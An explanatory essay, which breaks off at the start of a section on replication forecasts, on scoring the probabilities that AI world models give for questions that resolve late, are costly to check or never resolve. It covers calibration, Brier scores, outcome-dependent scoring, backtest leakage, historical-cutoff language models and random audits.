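# Degrees of unresolvability in questions posed to AI world models

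## What has to happen before a probability can be scored

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system that represents how the world works and uses that representation to make predictions. Some world models take a statement from a user and return the probability that it is true. The standard way to find out whether to trust such probabilities comes from forecasting, where people write their probabilities down in advance, wait for the outcomes and compare the two. This method requires known outcomes, but a world model can return a probability for almost any statement, including many whose outcomes come late, are very hard to establish or never come.

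Suppose that in October 2026 a user enters five statements into one world model and gets back these (invented) numbers:

1. It will rain in Montreal on January 1st, 2030: 20%.
2. The records software of a certain hospital, two million lines long, contains a flaw through which an outsider could read patients' files: 80%.
3. If the central bank raises its interest rate in December, unemployment will be higher a year later: 60%.
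4. Had the city closed its schools two weeks earlier in March 2020, fewer of its residents would have died that spring: 70%.
5. A pandemic will destroy organised society before 2050: 1%.

All five outputs have the same form, but they differ in what it takes to score them. Anyone with a rain gauge can settle the Montreal statement, provided that somebody still has the forecast on file in 2030. The hospital software either has the flaw or lacks it today, but specialists might need months to find out, so that forecast will be scored only if someone pays them. The unemployment forecast will be scored only if the bank raises its rate, and otherwise the scorer will discard it. The statement about the spring of 2020 can't be scored, because nobody will ever observe that spring with the schools closed earlier. The pandemic forecast can be scored in 2050 only if the answer is "no", because a "yes"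 would mean that nobody was left to score it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, called a Scientist AI, that would accept all of these. One part generates theories that explain a set of observations, and another, the inference machine, uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to any question X, including questions about hidden causes and counterfactual scenarios. (The paper uses "world model" only for the part that generates theories; in the wider sense, the term covers the whole system.) LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing the idea, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) limits the inputs to valid statements, which assert something true or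 false about the world, such as the Montreal rain statement. "Red is the best color" does not qualify until someone rewrites it as a claim about who prefers red.

This system should return a Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a prior over theories on a fixed body of data. Bengio and colleagues call such an output honest, and they are explicit that it can still be wrong, because the prior may be bad or the data too thin. Even if the outputs are honest in this sense, we need outcomes to check whether 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% are true.

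### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

A question resolves when its answer becomes known well enough for someone to score a forecast against it. A statement put to a world model counts as a yes-or-no question here. Somebody has to learn what happened and match it with the stored forecast. The wording also has to be clear enough to settle borderline cases. If the question is whether it will rain today, for example, the wording has to make clear whether two minutes of drizzle before midnight count as rain.

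Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Here is the record of an imaginary world model after 700 questions have resolved:

| Stated probability | Questions | Answer was yes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| 30% | 150 | 42 | 28% |
| 50% | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| 80% | 150 | 117 | 78% |
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 88% |

The gaps in the rows down to 80% are about what chance would produce. But in the bottom row, 88 or fewer yeses in 100 would be very unusual if the 95% probability were right and the questions were independent, so this system is overconfident near the top of its range.

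Calibration alone is a weak demand. In the table 322 of the 700 answers were yes, which is 46%, and a system that returned 46% for every question would have been perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Forecasters therefore also use a score that rewards telling the yeses from the noes. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared distance between the reported probability r and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0:

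(r − 1)² if the answer is yes, r² if it is no.

Lower is better. The record in the table averages 0.16, against 0.25 for a system that always returns 46%.

What makes the Brier score suitable is a property called propriety. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, define a scoring rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the probability distribution that the outcome really follows. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. If the true probability of yes is p, the expected score of a report r is

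p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it vanishes when r = p.

### Scoring probability, support and overlap

The choice of which questions to score has a large effect on the average score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p), with p below one half, should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even when the forecaster knows that probability exactly. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) would make it worse, in expectation, by answering a question with a known probability of 50%, because even the best possible report scores 0.25. Brier averages over different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare.

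Let x be the description of a question, meaning everything a scorer can note about it before the answer arrives, such as its subject, wording and deadline. The scoring probability s(x) is the chance that a question with description x will resolve and enter the record by a stated date. The support of the record is the set of descriptions for which s(x) is above zero.

Overlap is the part of some set of unscored questions that lies inside this support. Imagine that a company pays specialists to examine programs of up to 100,000 lines, picked by lot, and never anything longer. Unscored forecasts about programs of that size then overlap fully with the scored ones. If the unscored set also contains longer programs, the overlap is partial, and for the hospital's two million lines there is none, unless one describes the programs in a way that ignores their length. (How far one may do that is a hard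 question in its own right.)

Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2026 paper. Roughly, they count a statement as observable if it has a positive chance of entering the system's data directly, or if one could in principle deduce it from statements that do. Statements about agents' intentions and beliefs don't count as observable. Their distinction applies to single statements and concerns the system's training data, whereas support applies to descriptions and concerns the scored record. January 1st, 2030 will happen once, but the description "rain in a named city on a named day" covers any number of scored cases.

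The description matters even where every scoring probability is positive. Suppose a world model returns 80% for 200 weather questions, of which 180 come out yes, and for 100 software questions, of which 60 do. The 80% row of its calibration table then holds 240 yeses in 300, which is exactly 80%. The row looks perfect, but the system is too cautious on weather, where 90% came out yes, and too confident on software, where 60% did. If the scorer had picked equal numbers of each, the row would have shown 75%. A good row in a calibration table is evidence about the mixture of questions that went into it, and about other mixtures only to the extent that each kind of question can be checked separately.

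### When scoring depends on the answer

So far the chance of entering the record has depended only on things visible beforehand. It can also depend on the answer. Write the scoring probability as s(x, y), where y is the outcome, and for a fixed description let a be the chance that the scorer counts the question if the answer is yes, and b the chance if the answer is no. An unscored question adds nothing to the total. The expected contribution of a report r is therefore

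pa(1 − r)² + (1 − p)b r².

Its slope with respect to r is −2pa(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)br. Setting this to zero gives the report with the best expected Brier score:

r = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Averaging over only the scored questions, instead of counting the others as zero, gives the same formula, because it divides the whole expression by a number that does not depend on r. The formula is Bayes' rule, and it gives the probability of yes among the questions that the scorer counts. In odds form, it multiplies the true odds p/(1 − p) by a/b.

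If a and b are equal and above zero, however small, they cancel and the best report is p. Picking one question in a hundred at random, regardless of the answer, therefore doesn't change the best report and only reduces the number of cases scored. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of asking researchers whether ten findings would replicate. Truthful answers remain optimal as long as there is a chance that someone will try to replicate at least one.

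Scores can mislead when yes and no outcomes have unequal chances of being counted. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a true probability of 20%, so that about 200 come out yes and 800 no. If a, the chance that a yes is counted, is 0.9 and b, the chance that a no is counted, is 0.3, the scorer counts about 180 yeses and 240 noes. The frequency of yes among those 420 is 43%, which is also the best report according to the formula. A world model that correctly returned 20% every time would look badly underconfident, while one that returned 43% would look calibrated. Developers who train a system on such scores, or use them to choose between versions, push it towards 43%.

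Real records can easily have this defect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) discusses test questions that researchers generate from news reports after the fact. Newspapers mostly cover what happened and seldom report that something unlikely did not happen, so a tends to exceed b. Public judgement of experts has a stronger form of the same bias. Courts do not review experts' reassurances when no earthquake follows, but after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official over their failure to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

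Lerch and colleagues give a general form of the formula, which they credit to Gneiting and Ranjan. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome, the best report becomes the true distribution times that weight, rescaled. They show the size of the effect in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, comparing a forecaster who knew the mean of the distribution behind each outcome with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to that mean. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On outcomes above 1.64, about the highest 5%, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

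*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends the standard precaution of sorting forecasts by the probability stated and never by the outcome, which a calibration table already does. But this cannot help if the answers affected which forecasts reached the table, as with the 420 above. Knowing a and b does help. If each scored yes counts as 1/0.9 questions and each scored no as 1/0.3, the 180 and 240 turn back into 200 and 800. These weights have to come from knowledge of how the scoring worked. The record alone shows 420 of 1,000 questions scored, 43% of them yes, which would fit equally well with a true probability of 43% and questions picked for scoring at random.

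### Two ways for support to fail

The reweighting breaks down when a scoring probability is zero, and this can happen in two quite different situations.

There may be no scored question that resembles the one at issue, in which case a and b are both zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happens with the school-closure statement if its description includes the fact that it concerns a past that did not occur. Every report then has an expected contribution of zero, and the record provides no information about questions of this description.

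In other cases, similar questions enter the record only when they come out one way, which makes the record misleading. For the pandemic statement, a is zero, so if a world model returns a probability of such a collapse every year, every scored answer will be no. A report of 0% will earn a perfect score each time, and a report of 1% will do slightly worse even if 1% is correct. A long run of good scores on questions like this doesn't help distinguish a true probability of 1% from one of 20%, because every scored answer would be no in either case.

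Paleka and colleagues found ordinary versions of this in backtests of language models. In a backtest, researchers ask questions from the past whose answers they now have, and restrict the system to information from before the event. One example is "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021 and scored in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the only answer anyone could have had was no. The opposite case appeared in a benchmark of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, which included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A scorer in January 2024 could have known only a yes, because a no could not be known until 2036. Paleka and colleagues put the share of questions that had resolved early in this way at 3.8% or more in that benchmark. In another, they judged at least 10% of the questions trivial for a system that knows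 they have resolved, since it could answer them without any forecasting skill.

Their remedy is to keep a question only if the tester could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. In the notation above, this excludes any question for which a or b is zero at the scoring date. Waiting until 2036 would also work for the Sudan question, since either answer can enter the record by then, but waiting does not help with the pandemic question.

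### Lehmann's four classes

The closest existing classification of missing outcomes comes from the study of incentives. Lehmann reviews more than 25 schemes for getting people to answer truthfully when the asker cannot check their answers, a problem economists call information elicitation without verification. He distinguishes four classes by who can observe the truth and when.

In one class of questions, only the respondent can ever observe the truth, as when patients in a drug trial report their side effects. A second class is short-term forecasts, where the asker only has to wait, as when a firm asks for a forecast of next quarter's sales. A third class covers past events that the respondent saw and nobody can observe any more, such as a crime described by an eyewitness. The last class covers outcomes that would make the reward worthless. An employee whom the firm pays after the quarter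 ends has no reason to report a risk of bankruptcy, because a bankrupt firm may not pay. Experts on a catastrophic pandemic are in a similar position.

Lehmann's classification sorts questions by why a person might not bother to answer truthfully. It puts long-term forecasts and the effects of policies not adopted in the same class as the drug trial, since in each case the respondent can expect no reward that depends on the truth. But a world model's long-term forecast has a positive probability of being scored if the date is set late enough, while its forecast of a rejected policy's effect has none at any date. Catastrophes also pose a different problem for a world model. Lehmann's experts shade their answers because they would not be around to collect a reward. A world model collects no reward either way, but its scoring record would still lack every catastrophe that happened.

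## Questions that resolve late

The scoring probability s(x, t) is the chance that a question with description x has resolved and entered the record by date t, when the scorer closes the record. For the Montreal rain forecast, s is zero before January 1st, 2030, and close to one soon afterwards, so a late question like this one is outside the support of the record only temporarily.

For some late questions, the scoring probability levels off below one. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, points out that many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to judge, and that by the time a forecast falls due, nobody may be measuring the variable reliably any more. Scoring is outcome-dependent if the reason a question goes unscored is related to its answer, for example if a government that has collapsed stops publishing the statistics that would show the collapse.

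Questions that ask whether something will happen by a given date, like the earlier one about a civil war in Sudan, can resolve early only as yes. The scorer should therefore exclude them all until their deadlines pass, even those that have already resolved as yes.

### Twelve months of scores for ten years of questions

A question's horizon is the time between the forecast and the date its answer is due. Suppose testers ask a world model 1,200 questions on a single day, ten for each horizon from 1 month to 120 months. A year later, 120 of them, a tenth, have resolved. Their average horizon is 6.5 months, compared with 60.5 months for the full set. If the testers had instead asked 100 questions at the start of each month, with the same spread of horizons, only about 65 would have resolved by the end of the year, with an average horizon of less than five months.

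Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated over the year of scores, so that 80% of the statements it gave a probability of 80% turned out true. At ten years, it might be just as well calibrated, or only 55% of such statements might turn out true. The year of scores isn't enough to determine which. Reweighting doesn't help either, because statements with horizons above 12 months have zero probability of being scored.

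The unresolved questions can share a subject and wording with the resolved ones, and often the mechanism that produces the answer. If the description x leaves out the horizon, the overlap becomes full, but this is only safe where accuracy doesn't depend on the horizon. Rain comes close to this beyond the first few weeks. Small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow so quickly that forecasts for Montreal three months and three years ahead both rest on how often it rains there at that time of year. Apart from slow changes in the climate, three-month scores are good evidence about the three-year forecast, while next-day scores are not. For most political and economic questions, nobody knows in advance at what horizon accuracy levels off, or whether it does.

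### Expert forecasts scored after 25 years

Some of the best evidence on the gap between short and long horizons comes from human forecasters. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, the last of which resolved in 2022.

In 1988, 13 forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 states or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the 13 had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list of 21, and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Eleven of them had written on proliferation and nine on borders or secession. They worked at about a country a minute and chose from eleven probabilities, 0 to 1 in steps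 of 0.1. These are the average Brier scores:

| Subject and horizon | Came out yes | Always "no" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
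| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column represents a hypothetical forecaster who assigns every question a probability equal to the frequency of change observed later, which nobody could have known at the time.

Errors grew with the horizon on both subjects, but some of that growth is unrelated to skill. Little changes in five years, so always answering no gives an error of 0.02 on the five-year proliferation questions and 0.12 on the 25-year ones. The proliferation experts did no better than the base-rate forecaster at 5 years but had half its error at 25. On borders, the experts' error was about a third lower than the base-rate forecaster's at 5 years and about an eighth lower at 25. The five-year scores therefore did not predict which subject's experts would have the larger advantage at 25 years.

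The five-year proliferation scores also depend on a single event. Of the 42 questions, only the 1997 question about Pakistan had resolved yes after five years. At 25 years there were five yeses, for India, Pakistan and North Korea.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to three commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report how well the forecasters separated questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no. They measure the chance that a randomly chosen yes case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen no case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. As the horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, the proliferation experts' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and the non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. On questions about borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75. One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, attributed the difference to causal regularity. A state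 needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for each, whereas borders change in too many different ways. If he is right, the accuracy lost over a long horizon depends on the subject, so a scorer can't assume that the loss measured on one subject applies to another.

Long horizons also bring in a mistake that short questions can't expose. If an event has probability f in each period, independently, its probability over T periods is

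1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the risk stays constant, a 10% risk over five years becomes 41% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose by less than a constant risk implies, though the proliferation experts came closest. A forecaster could therefore be perfectly calibrated at five years and much too low at 25. A consistency check could catch this without waiting for any outcome. In this study the error was small, and the average probability stayed within six percentage points of the observed frequency at every horizon for both experts and non-experts.

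These results support only cautious conclusions. About 65% of the probabilities were zero, partly because the scale offered nothing between 0 and 0.1. North Korea's 2006 test counts as a yes in both the 1988 and the 1997 sets. Scoring the disputed China-India border outcome differently would alone change the 25-year border score from 0.15 to 0.17. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they attribute the predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

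They nevertheless extend the trend to 50 and 100 years by fitting a curve to the scores. On that curve, the border forecasts reach a Brier score of 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, shortly after 50 years, while the proliferation experts' scores stay well below that even at 100 years. This is weak evidence, because three horizons are too few to show whether the curve has the right shape. It rises towards 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong, whereas a calibrated forecaster's expected score can't exceed 0.25 at any horizon.

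Some of the 1997 forecasts are still open. The group gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, and the last of these resolves in 2097. The proliferation experts have scored better so far, with averages of 5% at 10 years and 11% at 25, against 13% and 18% for the rest of the group. Since no such use occurred, lower probabilities were certain to score better. At 100 years the averages are 40% and 42%, so even trusting the experts' record would barely help a reader choose a number.

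### Models that retire before their questions resolve

In 2022, one could still have asked many of the forecasters of 1997 about 2047. This is much less likely to be possible with an AI model. If a developer replaces its world model every 12 months, only one in ten questions, the share that resolved in the example above, will resolve while that model is in use. By the time the ten-year answers arrive, users will be consulting roughly its tenth successor, and the scores will describe a system that nobody relies on.

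If the description x names the model version, and the scorer only counts answers that arrive while that version is in service, the scoring probability of a ten-year question is zero at every date that matters. If x says only "a model from this developer", the old forecasts count towards the new model's record. This is reasonable if the new model uses much the same method with more data, but less so if the developer has changed what it trains the model to do. Testers can compare two versions at short horizons, where both have scores, but a match there doesn't guarantee a match at ten years. They should at least record the version with every forecast, and keep old versions usable so they can put new questions to both old and new versions.

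### Retrodiction and its leaks

Testers can avoid waiting for answers by running a backtest, also called retrodiction. If they restrict the current model to what people knew at a date T ten years ago, they can score its predictions for the following decade the same day. The backtest is valid only if no later information reaches the model.

Paleka and colleagues show how hard this is, even after testers have removed the questions that give away their own answers. Many forecasting systems search the web, and search engines don't enforce date limits reliably. Site owners update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments carry recent news. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that highlighted the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October. The ranking of results can also leak later information. A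 search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 ranked the city's Institute of Virology prominently, probably because the engine had learned the association during the pandemic. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) also counts as leakage later disclosures of events that were still secret at date T.

Filtering out the offending pages can make a system's score too good. Paleka and colleagues note that an article updated after the event may originally have suggested the wrong outcome. If the filter drops it, the system doesn't receive evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

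The other main channel is the model's training. Developers publish a date when a model's training data supposedly ends, but they mean this cutoff as a rough guide for users. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no knowledge of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, since newspapers were discussing the visit in October. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, discards every question that was already open before a model's recorded cutoff, and reports that tests without this filter can substantially overstate forecasting ability.

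Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well either. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites one finding that models given this instruction still show "a 52% gap to true ignorance", and another that models recall old economic series even when told to respect a historical cutoff.

Testing a model only on events from after its release is safest, since it can't have learned of these in training. But then no horizon can be longer than the time since release, so a one-year-old model can be tested only at horizons of up to 12 months. Short horizons are also a problem in training. Developers could train a model on settled questions in date order, so that it never sees an answer too early. Paleka and colleagues point out that by the time such a model reaches an event, it has already learned everything that came just before, so it practices only at short horizons.

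### Hindcast

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the search channel by replacing the live web with a fixed archive. The archive holds 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, and a query returns only items written before a date set for each question. The questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market, so the price on that date provides a human forecast for comparison. Nine openly available language models answered 216 questions, both from memory alone and with the archive. The archive lowered the Brier score of eight of them, with the largest relative drop for Qwen3-32B, from 0.234 to 0.179. It helped most on sports and awards, but made forecasts worse on entertainment, where nearly all the questions asked whether a song would reach number one that week. The answer was usually no, but fans' enthusiasm swayed the models toward yes.

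The choice of the 216 questions limits what we can conclude from these scores. Ye and colleagues wanted questions that Reddit had discussed in advance, and their automatic filter rated how strongly earlier posts supported the outcome that then occurred. Questions on which the posts had suggested the wrong outcome were probably less likely to pass the filter, which favors models that rely on the posts.

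They also balanced the yes and no answers. Of the 3,427 markets that had resolved yes or no, 576 (17%) resolved yes, compared with 106 of the 216 (49%) in the test. This is outcome-dependent scoring with a = 106/576 and b = 110/2,851. If these rates applied equally to all markets, then on a market with a 5% chance of yes, a model would get its best expected score by reporting about 20%. Comparing a model with and without the archive still makes sense, but its Brier score here is a poor guide to its calibration on Polymarket as a whole.

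Hindcast adds little on long horizons. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the median gap between the cutoff and the close of the market was 23 days, and an archive that begins in 2024 can't yet support a gap of even three years. Hindcast also doesn't address knowledge that a model picked up in training, so they relied on models older than the test questions.

### Language models from 1913 and 1930

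Developers can permanently keep later events out of a model's training data by using only old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which is about half that size and has a 1913 cutoff, and lists several other models, including a family with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. For a model whose training text ends in 1930, a question about 1955 has a horizon of 25 years and a question about 2020 has a horizon of 90 years, and researchers can already look up the answers.

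The tests so far measure surprise, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the text describing an event. Levine and colleagues measured it on nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, while surprise stayed comparatively flat for a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B.

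This suggests that the cutoffs mostly work, but surprise is a poor substitute for a forecasting score. A sentence about a 1960s event may contain words that nobody used in 1930, so a model could assign the sentence a low probability even if it assigned the event a high one. Every event on these lists also happened, so the lists include no questions whose answer is no. A proper test needs questions chosen without regard to their answers. For example, a tester could use the border question from the 25-year study, asking for the probability that the borders of each state in a 1930 atlas will change within 5, 10, 25 and 50 years.

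Leaks remain a problem even here. Old books have modern introductions and library stamps, and some documents are misdated. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks are especially damaging to long-horizon tests, because a model trained on text about a divided Germany can answer many questions about borders in 1955.

The models are also weak. On a set of easy science questions, TypewriterLM gets 43% right and talkie 56%, against 77% for a smaller modern model, although some of the questions would also seem strange to a reader from 1930. A bad 25-year forecast may therefore reflect a bad model more than a long horizon. For this reason, He, Lv and colleagues (2025), who train models with strict cutoffs for work in finance, describe the accuracy they measure in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*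 as a conservative lower bound. Luo and colleagues mention families of such models with a cutoff in each year from 2000 to 2024. The earliest could already be tested on 25-year questions about a world much closer to ours.

Adding more questions doesn't make up for testing on too short a span of history. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, because one election or pandemic can affect hundreds of answers at once. Only three separate 25-year periods fit between 1930 and 2026.

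Retrodiction can therefore test long-range forecasts, but only for models whose knowledge stops long ago, which excludes any world model in use today. Applying the results to a current model assumes that its accuracy falls in much the same way as the horizon lengthens. Developers could test this assumption by using their current method to build small models with knowledge cutoffs in, say, 1930, 1955, 1980 and 2000, and scoring each model's forecasts at one year and at 25 years. If these models' one-year calibration reliably predicted their 25-year calibration on some subject, the current model's one-year record would be evidence about its own 25-year forecasts on that subject. The contrast between proliferation and borders suggests that developers would have to establish this separately for each subject.

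## Questions that cost too much to resolve

The forecast about the hospital's records software goes unscored only because nobody has paid specialists to look for the flaw, so its scoring probability depends on whoever controls the budget. If an evaluator can afford to inspect one program in ten and chooses them at random, every program has a scoring probability of 0.1. An audit here means paying to establish the answer to a question chosen, usually at random, from a larger set.

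Whether a question costs too much to resolve depends on the budget and on how strict a standard of proof the evaluator wants. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, labels some questions unresolvable or too difficult to resolve, and calls the boundary "fairly arbitrary". One example is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. For such cases, the list proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would investigate and give its best estimate.

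### Auditing 100 claims out of 1,000

Suppose a world model has given 80% to each of 1,000 claims, and establishing whether a claim is true costs $10,000. Checking all of them would cost $10 million, while auditing 100 at random costs $1 million. If a share p of all the claims is true, the share among n audited ones has a standard error of about

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. If 80 of the 100 turn out true, the share among all 1,000 probably lies between 72% and 88%. An audit of this size would expose a model whose 80% claims were true only 60% of the time, but would usually miss one at 75%.

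Nobody will ever score the other 900 claims, but the audit is still evidence about them because the audited claims were chosen at random. The total number of claims hardly affects the standard error, which would still be 4 points if the 100 audited claims came from a million.

Greater precision is expensive because halving the standard error takes about four times as many audits. If the claims cover ten subjects equally and the evaluator wants a figure for each, 100 audits leave about ten per subject, with a standard error of 13 points. Low probabilities are also hard to check. Suppose the model had given every claim a probability of 1%. An audit of 100 claims would find none true 37% of the time if that were correct, and still 13% of the time if the correct probability were 2%.

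### Predicting a researcher's verdicts

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial of random audits with human forecasters. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher who tests books by checking some of their claims, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favorable to industrialization than continental Europe did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of its accuracy as a probability distribution.

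Nineteen forecasters, recruited through a mailing list for forecasting experiments, then predicted the distribution Van Nostrand would give for each claim after about 45 minutes of research. The organizers paid them a base sum, plus a bonus for beating the group's combined forecast. The forecasters did not know which claims she would examine, so they had a reason to work on all ten. The organizers drew eight at random, and she spent a total of six hours on those.

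The average of the forecasts predicted her verdicts well, with a log score of about −0.5, compared with about −4 for her own three-minute estimates. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, −0.5 corresponds to giving 70% to the right answer, and −4 to giving it about 5%. A second group, recruited from an online crowdwork platform, also scored around −4, but its members put in less effort and did not know who would judge the claims.

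The forecasters' time cost about 20% more per claim than asking Van Nostrand directly. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* puts the return per unit spent on them at 72% or 73% of the return on her own work. These figures imply that the forecasters supplied about 87% as much information as she did, at 120% of the price. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have been better value.

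The trial audited eight claims in ten, so it saved little by auditing at random. The organizers point out that the audit probability can be as low as one likes, so forecasters could cover 100 claims while Van Nostrand examined only ten. This would save her time but not money, because at the trial's prices, forecasting 100 claims costs as much as having her research 120. With a world model, each additional forecast costs very little, and nearly all the expense is in the audits.

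Honest reporting is still the best strategy when claims are audited at random, as in Lehmann's replication example. But people also need a reason to make an effort, and a good report earns less on average when an audit is less likely. If the audit probability falls from 80% to 8%, the organizers have to pay ten times as much for each scored claim to keep the expected reward the same.

The scores in this trial measure agreement with Van Nostrand, who could be wrong. Before judging, she read the sources and arguments in the forecasters' comments, with their probabilities removed, so she may have made some of the same mistakes as the forecasters. The organizers tested her consistency by having her spend another three hours on each of two claims drawn at random from the eight and, a week later, judge the others again from her notes. They found her highly consistent, which makes her verdicts easier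 to predict but doesn't show that they were correct.

### Why auditing only the cheap claims misleads

Some claims cost much more to check than others. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 claims cost $2,500 each to check and the other 200 cost $40,000 each, which still adds up to $10 million. The world model assigns every claim a probability of 80%. If 640 of the cheap claims (80%) but only 80 of the expensive ones (40%) are true, then 72% of the whole set is true.

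An evaluator with $1 million who wants as many audits as possible would check 400 cheap claims. About 80% would turn out true, with a standard error of at most 2 points, and the model would look excellent. Auditing more cheap claims would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would still be too high for the full set of claims. A model could plausibly be more accurate on cheap claims than on expensive ones, since a claim is often cheap to check because people have already written a lot about it, and a model trained on that writing may do better on it.

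The evaluator can audit cheap claims more often as long as each expensive claim has some chance of being audited. Suppose the evaluator audits 200 cheap claims (a quarter of them) and ten expensive ones (a twentieth), at a total cost of $900,000. About 160 of the cheap claims and four of the expensive ones turn out to be true, or 78% of the 210 audited. This still overstates the share of all claims that are true, because cheap claims are overrepresented in the sample.

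Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. Each audited claim counts as one divided by its audit probability, so a cheap claim counts as four and an expensive one as 20. The estimated number of true claims is then 160 × 4 + 4 × 20 = 720 out of 1,000, which is correct. In general, if claim i has audit probability πᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the estimate is

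the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over all audited claims.

A claim enters this sum with probability πᵢ and contributes yᵢ/πᵢ when it does, so its expected contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. The estimate is therefore right on average as long as no probability is zero. The same weights work for Brier scores. In this example the standard error is about 3.8 points. Auditing 100 claims drawn from the full set with equal probability would cost about $1 million and give a standard error of 4.5 points.

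These weights serve the same purpose as the ones that corrected for outcome-dependent scoring, but they are easier to get right because the evaluator chooses the audit probabilities and can write them down in advance.

A claim's chance of being audited may even depend on its forecast. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) suggests that predictions could guide which studies to repeat when resources are scarce. An evaluator might, for example, audit claims with forecasts near 50% more often than those near 95%. This doesn't distort a row of a calibration table if all the claims in that row have the same chance of an audit, but an average Brier score across the rows would need the weights.

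A random draw also doesn't guarantee that an audit will produce an answer. Inspectors can stop as soon as they find a flaw in the hospital's software, but they have to check all two million lines to establish that there is none. If the evaluator drops inspections that run out of money, "yes" answers are more likely to be scored than "no" answers, so scoring depends on the answer even though the draw was random. The budget for each drawn claim therefore has to cover whichever answer is more expensive to establish.

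### Forecasting which studies will replicate

The surest way to find out whether a published scientific finding holds is to run the study again with new data, but nobody can afford to do this for every paper. SCORE, a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, collected forecasts for thousands of papers in the social and behavioral sciences and tried to replicate some of them.

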